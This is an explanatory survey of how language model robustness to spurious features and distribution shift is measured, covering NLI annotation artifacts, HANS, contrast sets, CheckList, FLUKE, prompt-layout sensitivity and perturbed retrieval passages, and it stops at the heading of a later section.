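# Evaluating language model robustness to spurious features and distribution shift

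## What spurious features and distribution shifts are

Most tests of language models use examples that resemble the training data, so a high score does not show how the model reached its answers. The model may have relied on a property of the text that happened to accompany the right answer, in which case its accuracy lasts only as long as the two occur together. Research on robustness measures what happens when they do not. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes robustness in general terms as the accuracy of a model trained on examples from one distribution and tested on examples from another.

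Consider the task of deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Suppose the training data hold 500 positive reviews, of which 450 end in an exclamation mark, and 500 negative ones, of which 50 do. A model could learn to judge whether the reviewer recommends the film. It could also learn to look at the last character and answer "positive" whenever that character is "!". Sorting the reviews by two yes-or-no properties gives a four-cell grid:

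| | Ends in "!" | Does not end in "!" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 450 | 50 |
| Negative review | 50 | 450 |

The exclamation-mark rule is right on 900 of these 1,000 reviews, or 90%, and it will score about 90% on any test set with the same proportions. If each cell has 250 reviews, the mark carries no information about the label and the same rule scores 50%. If 450 negative reviews and only 50 positive ones end in "!", it scores 10%. Whatever the counts, it scores 0% on negative reviews with an exclamation mark and on positive reviews without one. Overall accuracy doesn't show these failures, so some evaluators report worst-group accuracy, the score on the cell where a model does worst. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, screens for them in the cell where the cue is present but the correct label isn't the one it suggests, because a model that follows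 the cue will keep making errors there at an elevated rate.

The exclamation mark is a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in some data but does not by itself determine it. The reviewer's verdict is the *core feature*, the property that determines the right answer for the task as intended. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature in place of the core feature. *Reliance* is the extent to which changing a feature, with the right answer held fixed, changes the model's output. If a model uses only the exclamation mark, deleting it from a positive review always changes the model's answer from positive to negative. A model that relies on the mark less might change its answer on one review in twenty.

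The toy example comes from He's 2022 talk on natural language processing (NLP), *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models*. In her version, every positive review ends in "!" and no negative one does, so two cells of the grid are empty. Both rules then fit the data perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer the intended one. Researchers sometimes empty those cells on purpose. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentions ambiance and no negative one does, with 4,279 counter-examples kept for testing.

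### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

The best-known example from real data is in natural language inference (NLI), where the task is to decide whether a premise sentence makes a hypothesis sentence true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers read premises taken from image captions and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier still scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets,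 against about 35% for the most common label.

The clues came from how workers wrote hypotheses to fit a requested label. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. To contradict it, the worker wrote that she was *not* taking money for the sticks. For a neutral hypothesis, the worker added a purpose by writing that she was helping to provide for her family. Across the dataset, "nobody", "no" and "never" were signs of contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the pictures showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short.

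Such hypothesis-only baselines remain a standard check. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small neural model given only the hypothesis scored 61.6% on SNLI, while the same architecture given both sentences scored 89.4%. The clues also appear in data written by a language model. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored 82% and 88% on pairs GPT-4 wrote, compared with 64% and 72% on SNLI itself.

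Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. They then compared the results of three NLI systems of the time, which saw both sentences, on the two groups. The best system scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that such systems rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The drop is consistent with that conclusion, but pairs without a giveaway word may also be inherently harder.

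Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models use the premise. They took SNLI examples that simple models already labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the right label changed. For example, one hypothesis says a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, and changing the premise's setting from a lush green field to the Sahara changes the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they had trained on full SNLI pairs, was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, neutral to entailment, its accuracy was 42%, which does not fit their summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%.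 Still, the model clearly used the premise much of the time. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in a prompt. It was less optimistic, concluding that full-input models may still rely on cues in the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

A hypothesis-only score measures whether a dataset contains a shortcut, but finding out whether a given model relies on it takes a separate test. The same distinction applies to automatic grading of spoken English. Word count rises with proficiency, so we would expect some correlation between word count and a machine's grades. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) therefore counts a shortcut as present only when the model's grades correlate with the cue more strongly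 than the human grades do.

### Irrelevant features and necessary features

"Not" and "!" are both spurious under the definition above, but they call for different treatment. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to the label, such as "!", from features that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it, such as "not". The title "Titanic" is also irrelevant. It may correlate with praise in a set of film reviews because famous films tend to get good ones, but replacing it with another title doesn't change the sentiment. Negation, however, affects the label. Given the premise "I love dogs", the hypothesis "I don't love dogs" is a contradiction and "I don't love cats" is neutral, so the label depends on both the negation and the words around it.

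They make the distinction exact with two quantities from the theory of causation. X is the feature, x is its value in a text (such as the word "not"), and Y is the label. Y(X = x) is the label the text would have if someone set the feature to x.

- Probability of necessity: PN = p( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y ). Take texts that have the feature and the label y, replace the feature with something else that fits, and see how often the label changes.
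- Probability of sufficiency: PS = p( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y ). Take texts that have neither, put the feature in, and see how often the label becomes y.

Both probabilities depend on the surrounding text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. They define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. Irrelevant features have low PN and low PS, while necessary features have high PN and low PS. Measuring either probability requires people to relabel altered texts, which is expensive, so in practice researchers often rely on knowledge of the task instead.

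A model is invariant to a feature if its output stays the same when the feature changes. Invariance to a film's title is desirable because changing the title doesn't change the correct answer. Invariance to "not" would cause mistakes, since adding or removing the word can change the correct answer. Evaluators should instead check whether the model treats "not" as enough on its own to determine the label, which requires examples that all contain the word but have different labels.

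Joshi and colleagues found support for this in an experiment on MultiNLI. They trained a large RoBERTa model on examples from only one side of the grid, where the feature gave no information about the label, and then tested it on the other side. When the feature was "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, it made little difference which side the test examples came from. The other feature was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. It counts as necessary because replacing a shared word usually changes the label. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had never predicted the label in training. The researchers attribute this to the two groups requiring different knowledge. For example, recognizing a low-overlap entailment may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Erasing word overlap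 from the model's internal representations sharply reduced task accuracy, whereas erasing "!!" did little harm. Unequal scores across the four cells are therefore good evidence of a shortcut when the feature is irrelevant, but much weaker evidence when it is necessary.

### Whether every single-word correlation is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive review. A competent reader would not decide on that word alone, because it can appear under a negation or in sarcasm. The paper's formal condition for a task with two labels is p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ. The authors grant that a system built only to sort reviews accurately should use "amazing", but they are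 concerned with tests of understanding.

Gardner and colleagues also model how such correlations arise. In their model, a writer draws examples from unbiased data. If an example pairs the cue with the unexpected label, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. Among examples that contain the cue, the share with the expected label is then 1/(2 − r). In the toy data that share is 0.9, which corresponds to discarding eight of every nine negative reviews that end in "!". Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the share at 0.9. To test whether models learn such correlations, Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model's probability for a label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the words with the strongest statistical link to that label than for the words with the weakest. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural,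 and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the condition treats different kinds of correlation alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise if the reviewers like pizza. Yet replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. The condition can also hold when the label depends on a word. If negated and plain phrasings are equally common in positive and in negative reviews, neither the negation nor the adjective correlates with the label, but changing either one flips the sentiment.

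Balancing the words in a dataset does not rule out shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows this with a four-line dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the data meet the strict condition. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Pairs could be balanced too, then triples, but continuing this way would eventually leave nothing in the data to learn.

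As the strict view holds, no single word determines the sentiment of a review. But that view is less useful for deciding what to test, since nearly every word in a real dataset correlates with some label. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. That seems correct, because a person can use word counts to find candidates but still has to decide which of them should not matter.

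### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is tested or used on. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and data from a different one are called out-of-distribution (OOD). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes, where x is the text and y is the correct label.

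In *covariate shift*, the distribution of texts, p(x), changes, but the right label for any given text, p(y | x), does not, as when a sentiment model trained on film reviews is used on restaurant reviews. In *label shift*, the mix of labels, p(y), changes, but the texts within each label, p(x | y), look the same. For example, after a bad product launch, four in five reviews might be negative instead of one in two, but the negative reviews are worded much as before. In *concept shift*, the same text gets a different label. If a shop that counted three-star reviews as positive starts requiring four stars, the text of a lukewarm review that was once labelled positive is now labelled negative. The terms vary between papers, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for what most others call concept shift.

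The toy grid shows how relying on a spurious feature causes errors when the distribution shifts. Eisenstein describes a grid of this kind with one number, α. The two cells where cue and label agree each hold (1 + α)/4 of the data, and the other two each hold (1 − α)/4. The training data above have α = 0.8. The exclamation-mark rule is right only when cue and label agree, so its accuracy is (1 + α)/2, which is 90% at α = 0.8, 50% at α = 0 and 10% at α = −0.8. A model that uses the review's verdict scores 100% at every α. A change in α is a covariate shift over whole texts, since each review keeps its meaning. But it looks like a concept shift if the exclamation mark is the only feature considered, because the chance that a review ending in "!" is positive drops from 0.9 to 0.1 as α falls from 0.8 to −0.8.

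Other shifts do not make the shortcut less accurate. If negative reviews rise to 800 in 1,000, but nine in ten positive reviews and one in ten negative ones still end in "!", the rule that "!" means positive still scores 90%. A model can therefore pass a test on shifted data while relying entirely on a spurious feature, if the shift does not change the link between cue and label. Concept shift, by contrast, can cause a model to fail even if it uses the core feature perfectly.

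The PunctuatedSST-2 dataset recreates the toy example with real film reviews. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that the final punctuation mark agrees with the label in 90% of reviews in one training set, 80% in another, and 10% in the test set. In one version, a quarter of the labels are also flipped at random. Because the true sentiment then matches the label only 75% of the time, a model makes fewer training errors by relying on punctuation than on sentiment.

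Evaluators can create an artificial shift by altering inputs. In the extreme case, they search for adversarial samples, which are inputs chosen because the model fails on them even though the right answer is clear. Evaluators can also use natural shifts, such as reviews from another source or in another dialect. Wang and colleagues noted that researchers had done little to establish whether robustness to artificial shifts carries over to natural ones for text, and that in image recognition it often had not.

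## Testing a trained model against a named feature

An evaluator who suspects that a trained model relies on a cue can test it without its training data or weights, using inputs in which the cue no longer predicts the right answer. The test has five steps. She first names the feature, which she may know from the task, from word counts or from an automated search. She then writes a rule that detects it, and produces inputs in which it changes while the right answer stays the same or changes in a known way. She checks those inputs, and finally she compares the model's outputs across them. These steps are easy for the exclamation mark, because the rule checks the last character, the edit deletes it, and the comparison counts how many reviews get a different verdict. Negation, sentence structure and writing style are harder to change without changing anything else, so test designs differ mainly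 in how people produce the inputs and how closely they check them.

### Sets in which the cue points to the wrong answer

One design tests the model on combinations of feature and label that are rare in the training data. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) does this for natural language inference with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set aimed at three shortcuts. A model that uses any of these shortcuts treats a surface resemblance between premise and hypothesis as proof of entailment.

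| Shortcut | Rule | A pair on which the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

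The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains exactly the same words. A model that only checks for shared words will predict that the hypothesis follows in both cases, so it will be right about the first and wrong about the second.

The training data gave McCoy and colleagues reason to suspect that models would rely on these rules. In MultiNLI, the overlap rule is right on 2,158 pairs and wrong on 261, and the constituent rule is right on 1,004 and wrong on 58. Even the 261 exceptions do little to steer a model away from the overlap rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about "not".

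To build HANS, the researchers wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense together in any role, because a model could reject "The book read the student" just for being absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in every grammatical pattern the templates need. Contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart for these pairs, so the researchers merged them into one label, "non-entailment". Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time.

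They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a pretrained model that was then state of the art. All four labelled nearly every pair correctly when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, most scores were below 10%. Joshi and colleagues showed that a gap between the two cases can come from missing knowledge when the feature is a necessary one, such as word overlap. Scores near zero are harder to explain that way, because a model that could not parse the sentences would guess and be right about half the time.

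But BERT did not apply the overlap rule to every pair. It scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 49% when the second sentence repeated the clause inside an "if", and 0% when it repeated the clause outside it.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, repeated the test with newer models. They fine-tuned 19 models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters and examined those that scored at least 85% on ordinary test data. The best HANS scores were 98.9% for lexical overlap, 71.2% for constituents and 70.3% for subsequences. (They also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which is inconsistent with these scores because each shortcut supplies a third of the pairs.) The best model no longer had trouble with lexical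 overlap, but 70% is not far above the 50% that a model would get by always answering "entailment". An 11-billion-parameter model that they trained on WANLI, a higher-quality inference dataset, did not fail on any part of HANS, even though it scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test data. The training data therefore seem to account for much of the failure.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, brought the design to models that receive the task as a prompt. Their Shortcut Suite covers six shortcut types. Three are the HANS shortcuts, with 3,000 pairs each. For the others, the researchers altered a balanced sample of 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI pairs:

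- *Negation:* they appended a supposedly self-evident phrase, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis.
- *Position:* they added "and red is red" or a similar phrase five times, at the start or end of the premise or the hypothesis.
- *Style:* they used a style-transfer model to rewrite the premise in the English of the Bible.

They ran eight models under four prompt settings, with or without three worked examples and with or without an instruction to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models, with no worked examples and no such instruction. The HANS columns cover only pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

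| | Ordinary pairs | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 53.8 |

GPT-4 made no errors on the overlap pairs, but adding one irrelevant phrase containing "not" lowered its score by 31 points. The added phrases had almost no effect on Llama 2 13B, but it failed nearly every constituent pair.

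Step-by-step reasoning helped most models on most sets. It raised GPT-4's score from 80.0% to 94.0% on the constituent pairs and Llama 2 13B's from 0.8% to 41.7%. But it does not reliably improve performance, since it also lowered GPT-4's score from 73.5% to 61.3% on the subsequence pairs and Mistral-7B's from 75.9% to 58.4% on the constituent pairs.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason step by step. Their Llama 2 results with worked examples fit this conclusion. Accuracy on the overlap pairs fell from 75.3% at 7 billion parameters to 48.5% at 13 billion and 3.6% at 70 billion. Without examples there is no such trend, and the 70-billion model did better than the 7-billion one on both subsequence and constituent pairs.

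A model can also score low on such a set because it gives the same label to most inputs. With worked examples, ChatGLM3-6B labeled every HANS pair an entailment, as it would if it relied entirely on all three shortcuts. But it scored only 35.6% on ordinary pairs, where guessing gives 33%, so it may have been answering "entailment" to nearly everything. A below-chance score is good evidence of a shortcut only if the model can do the task when the cue is absent.

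Besides accuracy, the suite measures how closely an explanation resembles the prompt, how often its steps are free of contradictions, the average of those two, and the model's stated confidence. Confidence rarely fell below 60% and was often well above accuracy. The contradiction measure did not rise and fall with accuracy. GPT-4's explanations were free of detected contradictions 34.7% of the time on ordinary pairs and 57.0% on the negation set, even though it got far more answers wrong on the negation set.

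### Minimal edits

HANS sentences come from templates, and a model may fail on them partly because they look unlike anything in its training data. Editing real examples avoids this problem. A *counterfactual edit* is a minimal change that alters only one feature of an input. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples from ten datasets. Each *contrast set* contains an original example and close variants with different correct answers. A model counts as *consistent* on a set only if it answers every example in it correctly.

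Suppose someone edits a positive review that ends in "!" to make it negative but keeps the exclamation mark. A model that labels every review ending in "!" as positive gets one of the two right, so its accuracy on the pair is 50%. Its consistency, the share of sets in which it gets every example right, is 0%. Consistency can be much lower than accuracy even when a model uses no shortcut. A model that is right on 90% of examples, with its errors scattered at random, gets all four examples in a set right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

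Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, which had been trained on the training data for nearly all the datasets. Its accuracy on the original examples was much higher than its consistency. Consistency had improved greatly on four datasets since 2020, but it was still low except on a set of film reviews. On BoolQ and DROP, two reading-comprehension datasets, accuracy had improved but consistency had not. Chain-of-thought prompting did not raise consistency on any dataset.

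*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method based on software testing. It uses a grid that pairs language capabilities, such as negation or word order, with three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple example that any competent model should get right. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, and a directional expectation test makes one that should change the answer in a known way. Invariance tests can therefore check whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature such as a film's title, while directional tests can check whether it uses a necessary one such as "not". In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

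Gupta and colleagues applied 53 CheckList tests to models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. All 19 models scored above 89% on the standard test set, but their CheckList scores were as low as 51%. No model reached 95% on even half of the tests, and on seven tests none exceeded 60%. Larger models generally did better, although accuracy on some tests fell by 10 points from one size to the next.

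CheckList leaves the choice of tests to the developer, who may overlook an important one. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) instead provides a fixed set of 17 tests, ranging from spelling and capital letters through active and passive voice to negation, casual style and Singaporean English. GPT-4o writes the edits, given an example and instructions for one change. The researchers discard rewrites that differ from the original by more characters than expected. Four crowd workers per example then judge whether the edit is correct and the text is still fluent. In a second round, workers label the edited text without seeing the original label, and the researchers drop examples with no clear answer.

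This yields about 100 edited examples per test for each of four classification tasks. For two generation tasks, the researchers used 13 of the tests, skipped the fluency round and checked the labels themselves.

The score, U, is the percentage of examples on which the edit changes whether the model is right. If oᵢ is 1 when the model is right on original i and 0 when it is wrong, and mᵢ is the same for the edited version, then

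U = (100/N) Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong count equally, on the view that a model that needs a particular wording has not understood the content. The average U across the tests was as follows, where lower values mean steadier answers.

| | Pronoun reference | Named entities | Dialogue contradiction | Instruction following | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
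| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 2.0 |

No model was the most robust on every task. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the two that reason at length before answering, did best on school maths and worst on named entities. The effect of an edit also depends on the task. Turning an active sentence into a passive one changed the outcome on 26.3% of pronoun problems for GPT-4o and 9.5% for GPT-5, but on only 2% and 1% of maths problems. Negation was the most damaging edit for instruction following, at 22% to 24% for every model, and for maths, at 7% for GPT-5 and up to 18% for Llama 3.1. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute the maths errors to memorisation, where the model solves the version it has memorised and overlooks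 the changed premise. That is plausible, but negation may also make some problems harder.

Warning GPT-5 about the edit helped little. On maths, Llama 3.1's average instability fell from 10.8 at 8 billion parameters to 4.2 at 70 billion, then rose to 5.5 at 405 billion. On negation, the three figures were 22, 17 and 18, so instability fell by a much smaller proportion as size increased.

With about 100 examples per test, small differences mean little. The 95% interval around GPT-5's 9.5% for passive voice, for instance, runs from 5.1% to 17.0%. Different temperature settings also weaken the comparison between reasoning models and the rest. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at temperature 1, which adds randomness to each answer, while the others ran at temperature 0. Some of the reasoning models' answers could therefore have changed on a second run of the same unedited text. This may partly explain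 why DeepSeek R1 had a U of at least 8 on every named-entity test, including those that hardly affected other models.

### Features of the prompt

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested how a model's accuracy changes with the layout of prompts that contain a few solved examples. A layout such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" has field names, a separator after each name, a divider between fields and a capitalization style. They wrote a grammar that varies the separators, dividers, capitalization and option numbering but keeps the field names and the order of the fields, so layouts it treats as equivalent should have the same meaning. They define the *spread* as a model's accuracy under its best layout minus its accuracy under its worst.

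The FormatSpread tool tests layouts on small batches of questions, because testing every layout on every question would take a lot of computation. It uses the results so far to draw a plausible accuracy for each layout, then tests the layout with the highest draw on another batch and updates its estimates. It uses half its evaluation budget to look for the best layout in this way and the other half to look for the worst.

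On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random layouts each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a separate search over 320 layouts. A spread can only grow as layouts are added, so the 10-layout and 320-layout figures are not comparable. More examples in the prompt, larger models and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

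Layout also changed which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. A leaderboard that uses one layout for every model can therefore rank two models with similar scores in the wrong order.

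Formatting is a spurious feature only in a loose sense. Every question in a prompt has the same layout, so the layout cannot help a model predict the right answer the way the word "not" or an exclamation mark can. A large spread in performance across formats shows that a model is sensitive to something irrelevant, but not that it follows a shortcut.

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change which letter is right, so an evaluator can shuffle the options and check whether the model still picks the same content. Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, and a model that always picks the first option will be right in six of them. "None of the above" makes sense only at the end, so questions that include it need care. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, cite Pezeshkpour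 and Hruschka's finding that language models are sensitive to option order.

### Features of retrieved documents

Yang and colleagues themselves look at retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. A prompt layout stays the same from one question to the next, but retrieved pages come in whatever style and format their authors chose. Their framework, SURE, alters five kinds of feature in a document:

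- *Style:* simpler or more complex wording.
- *Source:* a paraphrase by a language model.
- *Logic:* the order of the sentences.
- *Format:* JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown.
- *Metadata:* a timestamp or the site of origin.

The researchers began with 1,000 questions and 100 Wikipedia passages for each. They used rules to change format and metadata, and Llama 3.1 70B to write the new styles and paraphrases. They kept a pair of original and altered passages only if a language model judged that each entailed the other. They also dropped any passage that had lost the exact wording of the answer or gained it by accident.

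The model answers each question twice, once with each version of the passage. The *robustness rate* is the share of questions it gets right both times or wrong both times. The *win rate* is the share that go from wrong to right, and the *lose rate* is the share that go from right to wrong. The three add up to 100%, and the change in accuracy is the win rate minus the lose rate. A *prediction flip* is a change in either direction after an irrelevant edit. Mistral-7B was tested on questions it could answer unaided, with passages that contained the answer. Simplifying the wording gave a win rate of 7.67% and a lose rate of 7.33%, so 15% of the questions had a prediction flip, but accuracy only rose from 73.02% to 73.37%.

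Changing a passage's format can raise or lower accuracy. Putting passages in HTML lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on such questions from 63.91% to 55.75%, while Markdown raised it to 67.04%. A high robustness rate doesn't always mean good performance. When a passage lacked the answer and Mistral-7B did not know it, the rate was about 99% because the model was wrong both before and after the change.

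For wider comparison, Yang and colleagues made a smaller benchmark, SIG_Wiki, with 100 pairs for each alteration. They report these robustness rates, in percent.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 10.0 | 78.5 | 96.5 | 84.5 |
| Source | 15.5 | 76.0 | 93.6 | 87.3 |
| Logic | 20.0 | 88.6 | 95.6 | 83.3 |
| Format | 24.0 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
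| Metadata | 94.0 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 87.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B's low scores in the first column result from how the SIG_Wiki pairs were chosen. They came from cases in which both Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B had changed between right and wrong. Llama's 94% for metadata is hard to reconcile with that rule. On SIG_Trivial, a second benchmark with different questions and pages from a web search, the same model scored between 87.5% and 97.0%. SIG_Wiki can be used to compare the larger models on cases that were hard for two small ones, but not to estimate how often they would fail on ordinary documents.

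DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was less steady than DeepSeek-V3, the model it builds on. GPT-4o was generally robust but scored 89% when the passage was presented as coming from Twitter. Making Qwen2.5 72B write notes on the passage before answering lowered its score on four of the five types.

Fine-tuning on pairs of original and altered passages raised Llama 3.1 8B's style score on SIG_Wiki from 10.0% to 96.5%. On SIG_Trivial, the same training raised the score only from 87.5% to 88.5%, while training the model to prefer right answers over wrong ones raised it to 94.5%. The SIG_Trivial results are probably a better guide to how much training helps, because those examples were not chosen for the model's instability on them.

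### Where edits go wrong

An edit isolates a feature only if nothing else that matters changes with it. Adding "and green is not red" to a hypothesis introduces a negation, but it also makes the sentence longer and brings in an irrelevant topic. Shortcut Suite's position set gives a rough idea of how much these other changes matter, because it adds phrases like "and red is red", which contain no negation. GPT-4 lost 18 points on that set and 31 on the negation set, so the irrelevant text alone may explain part of the negation result. However, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often on the negation set, as a negation shortcut would predict. A closer control would add "and green is green" once, in the same place as the negation.

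SURE's style edits have the same difficulty, since a simpler passage has both shorter sentences and more common words. Whether a feature is irrelevant can also depend on the question. For example, a timestamp matters when the question is who is prime minister, but not when it is who wrote a novel. Yang and colleagues note this and say that their questions are generally not time-sensitive.

Edits can unintentionally change the right answer. In one of FLUKE's maths problems, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on varsity, and the question is how many students are not. The answer is 17. GPT-4o's edit inserted "not" before "on varsity" in the premise, which changes the answer to 7, so scoring against the original answer would mark a correct model wrong. In another problem, about blue birds in trees, the edit replaced one "blue" with the invented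 word "sprat", so it was unclear whether that group counted, and Otmakhova and colleagues rejected it.

Some edits often change the right label. Negation changed it in 53% of the sentiment examples and 49% of the pronoun examples, and swapping two people's roles changed it in 82% of the pronoun examples. New labels can also be wrong. For named entities with names from other regions, an average of only 59% of workers agreed on the majority label. Any wrong label can make the model look unstable.

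Shortcut Suite seems to contain an error of this kind. It relies on its added phrases being true in any context, but one of its six negation phrases, "and history never change", is not self-evidently true. A premise that entails the original hypothesis may therefore not entail the hypothesis with that phrase added.

Automatic checks can miss these problems too. SURE uses a model's entailment judgements to check that a passage has kept its meaning, but HANS showed that inference models can mistake shared words for shared meaning. This is a concern for passages with reordered sentences, which have exactly the same words as the originals. Yang and colleagues cite earlier human annotation in which a language-model checker did about as well as a dedicated inference model, but this supports using the checker only if the dedicated model is itself reliable on such pairs.

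Some tests use text that nobody would write. "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" is grammatical but odd, and a premise padded with five repetitions of "red is red" is odder. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model treated such a premise as a string of repetitions and answered "neutral". That answer is wrong, but it reveals little about how the model handles normal prose. Sclar and colleagues limited the risk of unnatural text by using separators and dividers from human-written prompts and ruling out unnatural combinations. FLUKE's crowd workers rejected half of GPT-4o's edits that swapped a simple word for one with a prefix or suffix, and 7% of its rewrites in casual style.

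Tests remain challenging even when awkward edits are rejected. On pronoun problems, the outcome changed on average 5.5% of the time after misspellings, 2.5% after punctuation changes, 15.8% after a switch to casual style, and 26.2% after a switch to the passive voice. Fluent edits were also more disruptive than typographical ones on most other tasks. The exceptions were named entities, where capital letters are a real clue, and instruction following, where models confused capitals in an instruction with instructions about capitals.

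## Planting a correlation and seeing what the model learns

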